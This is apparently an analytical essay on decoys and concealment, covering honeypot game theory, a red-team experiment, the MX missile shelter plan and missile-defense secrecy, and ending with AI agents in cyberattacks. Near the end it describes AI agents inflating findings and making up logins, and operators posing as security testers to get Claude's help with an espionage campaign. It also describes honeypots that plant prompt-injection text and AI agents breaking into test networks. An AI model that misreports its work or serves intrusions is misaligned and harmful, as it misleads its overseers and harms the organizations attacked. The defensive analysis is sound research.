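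Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models, but this part of the result is weak. Other models accounted for 3,873 thefts a year in the four states before the program, and the estimated change was a fall of 298, with a standard error of 236. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165, and a rise of that size would be larger than the whole reduction for cars with LoJack. The estimates have also changed a good deal since an earlier version, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, which concluded that thefts in neighboring states had replaced most of those prevented.

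In the United States, then, LoJack protected cars that didn't have it, while in Mexico it put some of them at greater risk. The most likely reason is that thieves could tell which cars had it in Mexico but not in the United States, though the two countries also differ in their police forces and markets for stolen cars. This affects who will pay for the device, because most of the benefit of a hidden one goes to other car owners. A recognizable one protects its owner partly by shifting theft to others, as other visible defenses do.

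In the Mexican program, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service after a free first year, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had paid. The risk of theft was 51% lower in the first year, when every car had the service, and 44% lower in the second. Thieves may not have realized that some owners had dropped out. If they did, covering 60% of the cars without revealing which ones deterred them almost as well as covering all of them.

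## Decoys and false signals

A decoy works even when the attacker can see it, unlike a hidden guard or tracker, which helps the defender only while it stays hidden. The attacker may list every machine on a network and still not know which ones are worth attacking, so the defender only has to keep secret which machines are decoys.

The usual decoy in computer security is the honeypot, a machine with no legitimate users that records everything an intruder does to it. An attack on a honeypot reveals the intruder's methods and wastes their time. It also raises an alarm, because nobody else has a reason to connect.

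### How many decoys, and how good

Suppose a company adds 40 perfect decoys to its 10 real servers. An attacker who picks one of the 50 machines at random has a 20% chance of hitting a real server. An attacker who cannot see which 40 of 50 targets are guarded has the same chance of success, because a strike on a decoy fails just as a strike on a guarded target does.

Most decoys aren't perfect. If a network has 10 real servers and 40 decoys, and the attacker can examine each machine and classify it correctly 90% of the time, nine real servers and four decoys will look real on average. A machine that looks real is therefore real 9 times out of 13, or 69% of the time. With *R* real servers, *D* decoys and accuracy *a*, the probability is *Ra*/(*Ra* + *D*(1 − *a*)).

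| Accuracy of the attacker's check | 10 decoys | 40 decoys | 90 decoys | 400 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 31% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% | 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% | 68% | 32% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 71% |

Decoys lose value quickly as the attacker's accuracy improves. To reduce an attacker with 90% accuracy to a 20% chance of picking a real machine, the company would need 360 decoys instead of 40. At 99% accuracy, it would need 3,960. Two different checks can be as effective as one more accurate check. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, a machine that passes both is real 95% of the time, even with 40 decoys.

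A decoy's alarm matters as much as its ability to divert the attacker. If hitting a decoy had no consequences, an attacker choosing machines at random could keep trying, and would reach a real server within five tries 69% of the time. On average, it would touch 3.6 decoys before the first real server. If each of those sets off an alarm, the defender has several chances to respond. An attacker that tries only machines that look real, with 90% accuracy, touches about 0.4 decoys on average, so the defender often gets no warning.

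### What a honeypot should imitate

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) studies networks whose servers differ in value. In its example, two real servers are worth 4 and 3 to an attacker, and the defender makes a honeypot look like a server worth 5. A naive attacker chooses the honeypot, but a more careful one may find it too good to be true and attack the server worth 4 instead. An attacker who knows only that one of the three is a honeypot can pick at random and expect at least 2.33, the average value in the worst case, where the server that appears to be worth 5 is the honeypot.

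The smallest version of the game has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot. The attacker knows these odds and sees what each machine appears to be worth, but not which is real. The attacker gains the server's value if it strikes the server and nothing if it strikes the honeypot.

| What the honeypot looks like | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|
| No honeypot | 1.5 |
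| Always a server worth 1 | 1.25 |
| Always a server worth 2 | 1 |
| Either, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| The same as the real server | 0.75 |

A honeypot that always looks valuable fails half the time, because an attacker that sees two targets with apparent values of 1 and 2 knows that the lower-valued one is real. The defender can't get the attacker's gain below 0.75.

Píbil and colleagues also solved larger games, with five real servers worth between 1 and 4 and up to five honeypots. A defender whose honeypots always imitated the most valuable server gained almost nothing from having more than one. The best strategy randomized what the honeypots imitated. It rarely imitated the least valuable kind of server, but it shifted toward less valuable kinds as the number of honeypots grew. With five honeypots, an attacker that chose at random did almost as well as the best possible attacker, because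 the apparent values gave it very little information.

In another version, the attacker can probe machines three times before it strikes. A probe correctly identifies a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. The defender then does better by making more of its honeypots look like the most valuable servers. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the exact method suits only small networks.

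### Disguising the real machines

A defender can also deceive an attacker without adding machines. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) considers a defender that changes how its real machines respond to scans. Suppose one of three web servers runs NGINX, the other two run Apache Tomcat, and the attacker's exploit works only on NGINX. An attacker that can tell the servers apart needs one attempt, but if all three look alike, it needs two on average, and each failed attempt may get it caught.

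Not every disguise fits every machine. In one example, three machines are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the attacker. One disguise fits the machines worth 10 and 0, and another fits those worth 6 and 0. If the worthless machine is disguised to look like the one worth 10, striking either of those two gains the attacker 5 on average, so it does better to strike the one worth 6. The disguise therefore lowers the attacker's gain from 10 to 6, even if the attacker knows which disguise the defender gives each kind of machine.

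Against such an attacker, the expected loss can't go below the average value of all the machines, which is 5.33 here. Disguises sort the machines into groups that look alike, and at least one group must have an average value as high as the overall average. A defender that could make all its machines look the same would reach this minimum.

The defender can do better against an attacker that trusts appearances. If the attacker always prefers machines that look like the one worth 6, the defender should give the worthless machine the same appearance, which reduces the expected loss to 3. But this leaves the machine worth 10 on its own, and an attacker that understood the scheme would strike it. In simulations with 10 to 20 machines, the defense designed for naive attackers did much better against them than the cautious defense did, but much worse against informed attackers.

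The disguises in this model never change, because administrators rarely reconfigure a network. The defender therefore doesn't have to randomize every day, but whatever the attacker learns about a machine stays true. A guard schedule that the defender redraws at random each morning doesn't have this weakness.

### When the attacker expects deception

An attacker that knows about decoys must decide how far to trust appearances. Game theorists analyze this decision with signaling games, in which one side knows a fact and sends a signal about it, and the other side decides how to respond. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* models a defender this way, one that can disguise honeypots as normal systems or normal systems as honeypots. Píbil and colleagues object that the defender in this model decides what every probe shows, so a rational defender would make the results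 random and the attacker would ignore them.

In practice, disguises sometimes fail. In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) ask how honeypot design should change when attackers can detect honeypots. Their later paper, *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017), models an attacker who detects deception with some probability. The model becomes an ordinary signaling game when that probability is zero and a Stackelberg game with complete information when it is one.

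Fuchs and Khargonekar show the limit of what deception can achieve in *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*. In their example, a drug dealer hides a stash in either a community center or a warehouse, and the police can raid only one. Informants tell the police where it is, but the dealer can bribe them to lie, and the police know this. Bribery can cancel the benefit of having informants, but it can't leave the police worse off than they would be without them, because the police can always ignore the tips.

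If the informants give false reports only when bribed, the dealer either hides the drugs in the community center and bribes nobody, or hides them in the warehouse and bribes every informant to name the community center. The police hear the same story in both cases, so they learn nothing from it. But each additional informant requires another bribe, and the dealer stops lying once the bribes cost more than the lie is worth. This matches Jones's Lemma, a maxim named after the scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information. A decoy server is likewise harder to pass off as real if an attacker can check its network traffic, files and users as well as its response to a scan.

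Decoys can also deter an attacker that knows about them. Suppose an attacker gains 3 by hitting a real server and loses 1 by hitting a decoy, because the defender learns its methods. The attacker needs at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a real server to break even. With 10 real servers, 31 decoys are enough to keep it away if it can't tell them from real servers. If the attacker can classify machines with 90% accuracy, the defender needs more than 270 decoys. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) derives the best ratio of honeypots to normal machines from a fuller model of this kind.

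### Real machines that pose as honeypots

If attackers avoid honeypots, a defender may gain by making real machines look like them. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, suggest leaving traces of honeypot software on ordinary systems.

An attacker who suspects a honeypot must decide whether to continue or move to another machine. Suppose it takes one minute to scout a new machine and 30 minutes to break into it, and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as a normal machine. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that its current target is a honeypot, the target's expected value is 60% of a normal machine's. The attacker should therefore continue only if the attack will take at most 60% of the 31 minutes that a fresh start would take. Allowing for the harm of being observed on a honeypot lowers this limit to about 18 minutes.

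The calculation depends on what the attacker believes, not on what the defender has installed, so Rowe and colleagues argue that a defender could get some of the benefit just by spreading stories about fake honeypots. However, their model assumes that the next machine the attacker tries is a normal one. A rumor about a whole network makes every machine on it equally suspect, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. The rumor works only if it makes the attacker give up or attack a different network.

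Fake honeypots work only if there are also real ones. An attacker that can't tell them apart faces the same odds with ten servers that look like honeypots among 30 real honeypots as with 30 decoys among ten servers. With the payoffs of 3 and 1 from the earlier example, 30 honeypots can therefore deter attacks on the group only if it contains fewer than ten lookalikes. If attackers found out that an organization had no honeypots, the traces would deter nobody.

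Rowe and colleagues also ran a real honeypot on the internet and found that attacks on it decreased over time. They suggest that attackers may have recognized it and stayed away. The decrease could have had other causes, so better evidence has to come from controlled experiments.

### Professional attackers on a network of fakes

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with more than 130 red-teamers, security professionals whom organizations hire to attack their own networks. Each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated network of 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For about half of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did but rejected every login and exploit. Some people in each half read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

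In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results for 123 participants. One measure was how often participants used EternalBlue, a well-known exploit that worked on several of the real Windows machines.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported per person | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines per person | People who copied valuable files |
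|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2 |

The decoys slowed people down. The groups with decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits and launched fewer EternalBlue attacks on real machines. Everyone in these groups set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. About 52% of their commands that contained a machine's address targeted decoys. Since half the machines were decoys, this is roughly what one would expect from people who couldn't tell decoys from real machines.

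Warning people about deception didn't help them. Those who faced decoys and had been warned made the least progress on most measures. They touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't been warned, apparently because they were looking for the deception. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

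Only 11 of the 30 people who received a warning tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who did not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning slowed people down. The warning may also have made them more careful about which machines they tried to enter, which would help the attacker.

Comparing the two groups without decoys tests whether belief in deception is enough by itself. Warned participants reported fewer successes, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. One participant complained that the network "was filled with deception" and spent most of the day on false leads, although it had no decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the simulated network was too tidy, while a real one has mistakes and oddities that a suspicious intruder could take for tricks. The idea that rumors alone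 can protect a network is plausible in theory but has little experimental support so far.

The experiment has other limits. Participants had one day, while more than half said that their usual jobs last a week or more, and nobody risked arrest. The paper tests many measures and leaves out most of the comparisons that weren't significant, so any single result deserves some caution. The general pattern is more convincing, especially as an earlier experiment, the Moonraker Study, found something similar with a different kind of deception, software that gave false responses to commands that intruders typed on a machine. Fewer people completed the task with deception than without it, and those who did took longer.

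### AI agents and honeypots

AI agents can now carry out such attacks. In these agents, a language model chooses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. As *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) explains, a fixed attack script may keep attacking a honeypot, while an agent can notice signs of deception and reconsider.

How often agents recognize honeypots depends heavily on what they know about them. *Rouxii* (2026) examines an AI agent for security testing that is given explicit knowledge about deception. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19% without them. If these figures are the shares of decoys that the agent recognizes, and it never rejects a real server, the clues raise its chance of attacking a real server from 24% to 89%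 in a network of 10 real servers and 40 decoys. The defender would need 27 times as many decoys to bring that chance back to 24%.

Human red-teamers, by contrast, did worse after a warning, but they had read only that there might be deception, whereas the agent knew what to look for. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also expect decoys to work less well if the attacker learns details such as which product the defender uses. Attackers can easily learn such details about open-source honeypots, because anyone can study how they behave.

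The improvement from 19% to 97% came from the prompt, so it doesn't show that newer models recognize decoys better than older ones. There is more reason to expect progress against honeypots that use prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model may mistake for instructions. Several research groups built such honeypots in late 2024. The text could make an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own attack. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such text, so these traps will probably become less effective.

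Ordinary fakes can work even on an AI agent that is very good at resisting planted instructions, because the agent may still try a password it finds in a file. *Optional Traps* (2026) tests AI agents against fake assets and a canary credential, a login that no legitimate user needs, so any use of it raises an alarm.

AI also makes decoys easier to build. Píbil and colleagues treated convincing honeypots as scarce because someone had to simulate realistic users and network traffic, but a language model can automate much of this work. It can also adapt the decoy during an attack. For example, AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the intruder has done so far, and AgentTrap generates responses consistent with its earlier ones. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to write the plans and rules for its honeypots in advance. Clues that expose a popular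 open-source honeypot may not expose decoys that a model made for a particular network.

Early results for the defender are good. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports that AgentSnare prevented any real break-in on 15 tasks based on known software vulnerabilities, with three attempts at each. *Rouxii* mentions another set of traps for AI agents that protected all eleven machines in a test, mostly without prompt injection. These samples are small. Even if agents could break in on 18% of such tasks, there would be about a 5% chance of no successes in 15.

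A defender that replaces a real password with a fake one sets a trap but also removes a weakness, so the attack might have failed even without the trap. *Optional Traps* therefore includes a network with the same weakness removed and no decoys. Only the difference between that network and the one with decoys measures what the deception adds.

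## Hidden missiles and secret interceptors

An empty missile shelter works as a decoy if nobody can tell it from an occupied one. Around 1980, the US government planned to protect its land-based nuclear missiles with thousands of such shelters, and its analysts calculated how much the secrecy would help. At the time, about a thousand missiles stood in concrete silos whose positions the Soviet Union knew. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) expected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90% of these missiles by the mid-1980s.

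The Air Force was developing a larger missile, the MX, and needed somewhere safer to put it. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) compares thirty ways to base intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), including on airships and on ships on inland waterways. President Carter chose a shell game, which Medalia (1981) describes in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*. The plan would hide 200 missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, moving each missile within its own cluster of 23 shelters. The system would cost $40.7 billion to develop and build, in 1982 dollars. Congress approved it, but President Reagan dropped the shelters in October 1981, before construction began.

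### How many warheads an attack would take

If every Soviet warhead worked, an attacker that knew where the 200 missiles were would need 200 warheads to destroy them. An attacker that didn't know would need 4,600, one for each shelter. It would then use 23 warheads, rather than one, to destroy each missile and the ten warheads it carried. The Department of Defense wanted an attack to use up more warheads than it destroyed, and hoped this would deter the Soviet Union from trying.

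Medalia assumes that a warhead has an 85% chance of destroying its target shelter, a figure from a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). If the attacker has *W* warheads for *S* shelters and *W* is no larger than *S*, the share of missiles that survive is 1 − 0.85*W*/*S*. With more warheads than shelters, the attacker can target some shelters twice.

| Warheads in the attack | Missiles that survive if their locations are secret | Missiles that survive if the attacker knows their locations |
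|---|---|---|
| 200 | 193 | 30 |
| 400 | 185 | 4.5 |
| 2,700 | 100 | 0 |
| 4,600 | 30 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 17 | 0 |
| 9,200 | 4.5 | 0 |

The Air Force planned for about 2,700 warheads, assuming that an arms treaty would limit Soviet forces. Secrecy would then save half the missiles. But OTA estimated that without a treaty, the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the shelters by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive an attack, the United States would have needed 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990 and 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters by 1995. The formula above gives the same result.

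Hiding the missiles therefore saves many of them only if there are more hiding places than warheads. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered a cheaper system with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. An attacker with 2,700 warheads could send two to every shelter, and about two missiles would survive, at a cost of roughly $14.5 billion per surviving missile. The 900 empty shelters would use up 1,800 Soviet warheads without saving any missiles.

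Critics also pointed out that the Soviet Union could count the shelters, while the United States could only estimate the number of Soviet warheads. Soule and Davison looked at a slightly different design, with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters. Doubling the number of shelters to guard against 4,500 unexpected warheads would have added as much as $14 billion to the design's cost of about $35 billion.

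### Keeping the locations secret

Sensors can still detect a missile in a closed shelter by its mass, its heat, its disturbance of the magnetic field, and the traces of chemicals and radiation it emits. Soviet agents might plant sensors beside the roads, and satellites might watch the trucks that moved the missiles.

The Air Force planned to put a simulator in every empty shelter. In the final design, this was a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the missile and its launcher. A truck that visited one shelter in a cluster would stop at all 23, and at each it might deliver a missile, collect one or just exchange simulators. In the version that Soule and Davison describe, the simulators also produced heat and noise, contained chemicals that would register as rocket fuel on a sensor, and drew the same electric current as a missile. Crews would make fake repairs at empty shelters.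 This equipment would have cost more than $900 million, less than 3% of the total, but if it failed, the rest of the money would have been wasted.

According to Medalia, OTA called keeping the missiles' locations uncertain "the equivalent of a new technology." If the Soviet Union could tell which shelters held missiles from even a single sign, it could attack 200 shelters instead of 4,600. The missiles would move only about twice a year, so an attacker would have months to use what it had learned.

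Even a mediocre sensor would have helped the attacker a great deal. Suppose the sensor classifies each shelter correctly with some probability, independently of the others, and the attacker sends one perfect warhead to every shelter that looks occupied.

| Accuracy of the sensor | Warheads sent | Missiles destroyed | Warheads needed to destroy as many without a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2,300 | 100 | 2,300 |
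| 80% | 1,040 | 160 | 3,680 |
| 90% | 620 | 180 | 4,140 |
| 99% | 242 | 198 | 4,554 |

The clusters made leaks more damaging. They were an arms control measure that let Soviet satellites check that no cluster held more than one missile. But as Soule and Davison note, an attacker who knows this and finds a cluster's missile also learns that the cluster's other shelters are empty. Suppose an attacker with 2,700 warheads finds half of the 200 missiles. It can send two warheads at each missile it found and ignore the other 2,200 shelters in those clusters, which leaves 2,500 warheads for the remaining 2,300 shelters. Only about 16 missiles survive, compared with 100 if it had found none. If any shelter could have held a missile, the same leak would have left about 55. This is another example of the problem of correlated placements, caused here by a rule that both sides had good reason to want.

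Neither side could be sure the secret was safe. Soule and Davison warn that the danger of detection can never be completely eliminated, and that the United States might get little or no warning of a Soviet breakthrough. A scientist at Los Alamos thought that concealment would work in the 1980s but doubted that it still would 20 or 25 years later. Supporters replied that a team of American experts, with better information than any Soviet spy, would keep trying to find the missiles and fix whatever gave them away. They also doubted that Soviet leaders would stake their country's survival on having found nearly all of them. That seems a fair point about deterrence, though it would help little if war came anyway.

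### One interceptor for every missile

The United States was also developing a short-range interceptor that could hide in one of the empty shelters and destroy incoming warheads a few kilometers above the ground. Secrecy would have made it far more effective.

Suppose each cluster has one missile and one interceptor, and all weapons work perfectly. If the attacker sends one warhead to each of the 23 shelters, the defender lets 22 hit empty shelters and shoots down the one heading for the missile. The attacker doesn't know which shelter the interceptor will protect, so it has to send two warheads to each. The interceptor therefore raises the number of warheads needed to destroy one missile from 23 to 46, and to destroy all 200 from 4,600 to 9,200. If the attacker knew where the missile was, it would need only one extra warhead to overcome the interceptor.

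Planners call this preferential defense because the defender protects only the targets it most wants to keep. If the 200 interceptors protected shelters at random, they would save about nine missiles from an attack with 4,600 warheads, instead of all 200. Preferential defense works even with imperfect interceptors. If interceptors succeed 70% of the time and warheads 85% of the time, about 149 missiles survive that attack, compared with 30 without interceptors.

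However, using the defense reveals where the missile is. After the first wave, the one shelter still standing in a cluster is the one with the missile. An attacker that could see this would need only one more warhead to destroy it, or 24 in all. Supporters of the system considered such an attack unrealistic, because Soviet satellites and sensors might not survive the first wave and the United States could launch its missiles before the second.

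Medalia reports other objections. The interceptor had to be close to the missile, so an attacker who found the interceptor could narrow the search for the missile to a few shelters. It had to look like both a missile and a simulator, yet it needed a working radar. OTA doubted that it could easily be made to work with nuclear explosions about a mile away. A full system would also have violated the 1972 treaty on missile defense.

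Preferential defense can also help when the attacker knows where the missiles are but not how the defender will use its interceptors. Suppose 300 missiles are in known silos, the defender has 300 interceptors that can reach any of them, and the attacker has 600 warheads. If the defender assigns one interceptor to each silo, the attacker sends two warheads to each and destroys all the missiles.

The defender can instead randomly assign two interceptors to 100 silos, one to another 100 and none to the remaining 100. One warhead then destroys a given silo with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/3 and three with certainty. Each warhead raises the expected number of destroyed silos by at most 1/3, so 600 warheads destroy at most 200 silos on average, however the attacker divides them. If the attacker learned the assignments, it could send each silo one more warhead than it has interceptors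 and destroy all 300. As in the General Lotto game, varying its forces helps the defender only if the attacker can't see them.

### Secret interceptors against North Korea

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, quantify this kind of secrecy for a hypothetical North Korean attack in 2010. The defender has two cruisers, a destroyer and two land-based batteries to protect 12 targets in South Korea and Japan. It positions them first, and the attacker then chooses its targets. The model measures damage by adding up the values of the targets hit, counting a target's value once for each missile that hits it.

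In the simplest case, with at most one missile per target, the expected damage is 103 without a defense. If the attacker can see both the interceptors' positions and which missile each would engage, the damage is 22.7. If the attacker can see only the positions, the damage falls to 1.0, and hiding the positions as well doesn't reduce the damage further.

A heavier attack, with up to ten missiles per target, gives the defender more reason to hide its positions.

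| What the attacker knows about the defense | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| There is no defense | 829.9 |
| All positions and assignments | 456.1 |
| All positions, but no assignments | 394.4 |
| Positions on land only | 355.5 |
| Nothing | 152.2 |

Hiding the ships lowers the damage by 38.9, about as much as the destroyer itself does. But if the attacker can secretly move its missiles to other launch sites, hiding the ships makes almost no difference.

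Brown and colleagues put the value of complete secrecy at 303.9 relative to an attacker that sees everything, and at 242.2 relative to one that sees only the positions. The smaller figure is more realistic, because a real defender doesn't have to assign its interceptors until it has seen the attack.

Even the smaller figure is probably much too high. In the calculation, the attacker "knows nothing whatsoever" about the hidden interceptors and plans as if they didn't exist. The defender then puts them in the best positions against that plan. This measures the value of complete surprise, but North Korea presumably knows that the US Navy has ships that can shoot down missiles.

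In an example from the same paper, a defender has two targets and two interceptors, an attacker has two missiles, and all the missiles and interceptors work perfectly. If the attacker can see which target each interceptor protects, it always destroys one target. If it knows about the interceptors but not their assignments, the defender can choose with equal probability between protecting the first target twice, protecting the second twice and protecting each once. The attacker then destroys one target two thirds of the time, however it divides its missiles between the targets. If the attacker doesn't know about the interceptors and the defender can respond to its plan, it destroys nothing. Secrecy about the assignments therefore saves a third of a target on average, but the surprise method would put the saving at a whole target.

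### Are hidden forces getting easier to find?

Soviet sensors were never tested against the MX shelters, but the same question now arises for missiles on trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Accurate weapons threaten hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens forces that depend on concealment. They concede that countries with enough resources can still keep their forces safe, though at considerable cost.

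AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes truck-mounted missiles as extremely difficult to locate for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy with accurate, current positions. Better weapons therefore help an attacker little, and success depends almost entirely on finding the trucks and reaching them before they move. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concludes that AI and other advanced technologies are making the United States and others increasingly able to do this.

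Critics object that such arguments focus mainly on the side doing the searching. In a 2018 letter to a newsletter of the American Physical Society (APS), they asked for a comparison between hiders and seekers. Sensor networks, for instance, may become more vulnerable to jamming, and satellites to attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies, combined, could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but could also give the owners of these weapons better warning and communication and new ways to deceive an enemy.

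The best recent evidence for the seekers comes from two campaigns in 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* points to Israel's operation against Iran, which greatly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with missiles, and to Ukraine's strikes on Russian strategic bombers. It argues that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than their numbers suggest. However, the bombers stood in the open at known airfields, and Israel relied on intelligence and covert operations as well as aircraft. Neither case shows how well sensors and AI alone would find launchers that had scattered and were trying to hide. Iran also still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and the campaign would have been a disaster for Israel if they had carried nuclear warheads.

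Disarming a nuclear power is much harder than finding a single unguarded target, because the attacker has to find nearly all of the weapons. With a sensor that is 90% accurate, the attack on the MX shelters would still leave 20 missiles with 200 warheads. If each launcher has a 90% chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, an attacker has a 35% chance of eliminating a force of ten and practically no chance of eliminating a force of a hundred. This is one reason to expect small arsenals to become vulnerable first. The independence assumption favors the defender, though, since a sensor that can detect one camouflaged launcher may be able to detect them all.

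Submarines can hide anywhere in the ocean, but each carries a large part of the force. By Medalia's count, five Trident submarines would carry 960 warheads, nearly as many as would be on the 100 MX missiles that were supposed to survive an attack. An enemy that found those five submarines could destroy as many warheads as it could by finding 96 MX missiles on land.

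## What AI systems can find out about networks and institutions

AI agents can search for much of what an attacker wants to know about a company or a government office, because the information is on computers, either inside the organization's network or on public websites. Finding a hidden missile, by contrast, takes satellites, aircraft or spies. An attacker may want to know where the defenses are now, how the defender has placed them in the past, or what the defender hides, such as a weak site or the name of an employee with access. Researchers have measured how well AI agents explore networks and identify people. There is much less evidence on whether agents can work out a defender's habits.

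### Exploring a network as it stands

The best recent evidence on networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest range. An agent must find out which machines exist, what protects them and which accounts can reach them before it can attack, so the results measure reconnaissance and attack together.

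Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections and follows many standard defensive practices. The designers left a weak route for the models to find on earlier ranges, but not on this one. The agents started with network access but no login, and had to take control of the research section's Windows systems.

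| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that would be high for a network with no planted weakness. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

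The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the results can't show whether a defender would have noticed the reconnaissance. Fifteen hours of experiments on a company's internal services might well set off alarms if a security team were on duty. The earlier calculations of the value of reconnaissance also assumed that the attacker loses nothing by looking and that nobody reacts.

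Several other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. An error in the setup let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, much as if they already had a foothold in the network. Zorz adds that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve on it.

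There is no human time to compare with the 15.4 hours. Some news coverage compared the fastest run with the five months it took to create the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. AISI estimates that people would take about 20 hours to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. That network was weakly defended and had a planted route, so the improvement by November was very large.

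Zero Energy did not cover avoiding detection, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes it among 22 short challenges, which also cover network attack and finding and exploiting flaws. The model solved 20 of the 22 at least once. However, an intruder that gets caught may not have a second attempt, and hiding from a security team for days is much harder than a short, well-defined evasion task. Irregular also tested the model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

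### A spying campaign run largely by AI

AI companies can also see how attackers use their models against real organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. To get the model's help, the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses.

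People chose the targets, and Claude did nearly all the reconnaissance. It listed each target's systems, examined how users logged in and looked for weaknesses, working on several targets at once. In one break-in, it mapped the internal network and picked out the valuable databases without human guidance. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign.

In one example, which runs from the first scan to exploring the inside of a network, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes, mainly reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes per four-hour operation, one person could supervise 24 operations at once. Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the task.

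The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate, so we can't calculate how much a look by this agent was worth. The problem has probably shrunk since then, because an agent that relied on many false findings could hardly have solved Zero Energy in every run.

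The campaign was noisy, with Claude making several requests per second at its peak. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and spent ten days tracing it. During that time it banned accounts and warned the affected organizations. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of those organizations had already noticed the scanning. An attacker who runs a freely available model on private computers avoids this kind of detection, because no AI company can see what the model is doing.

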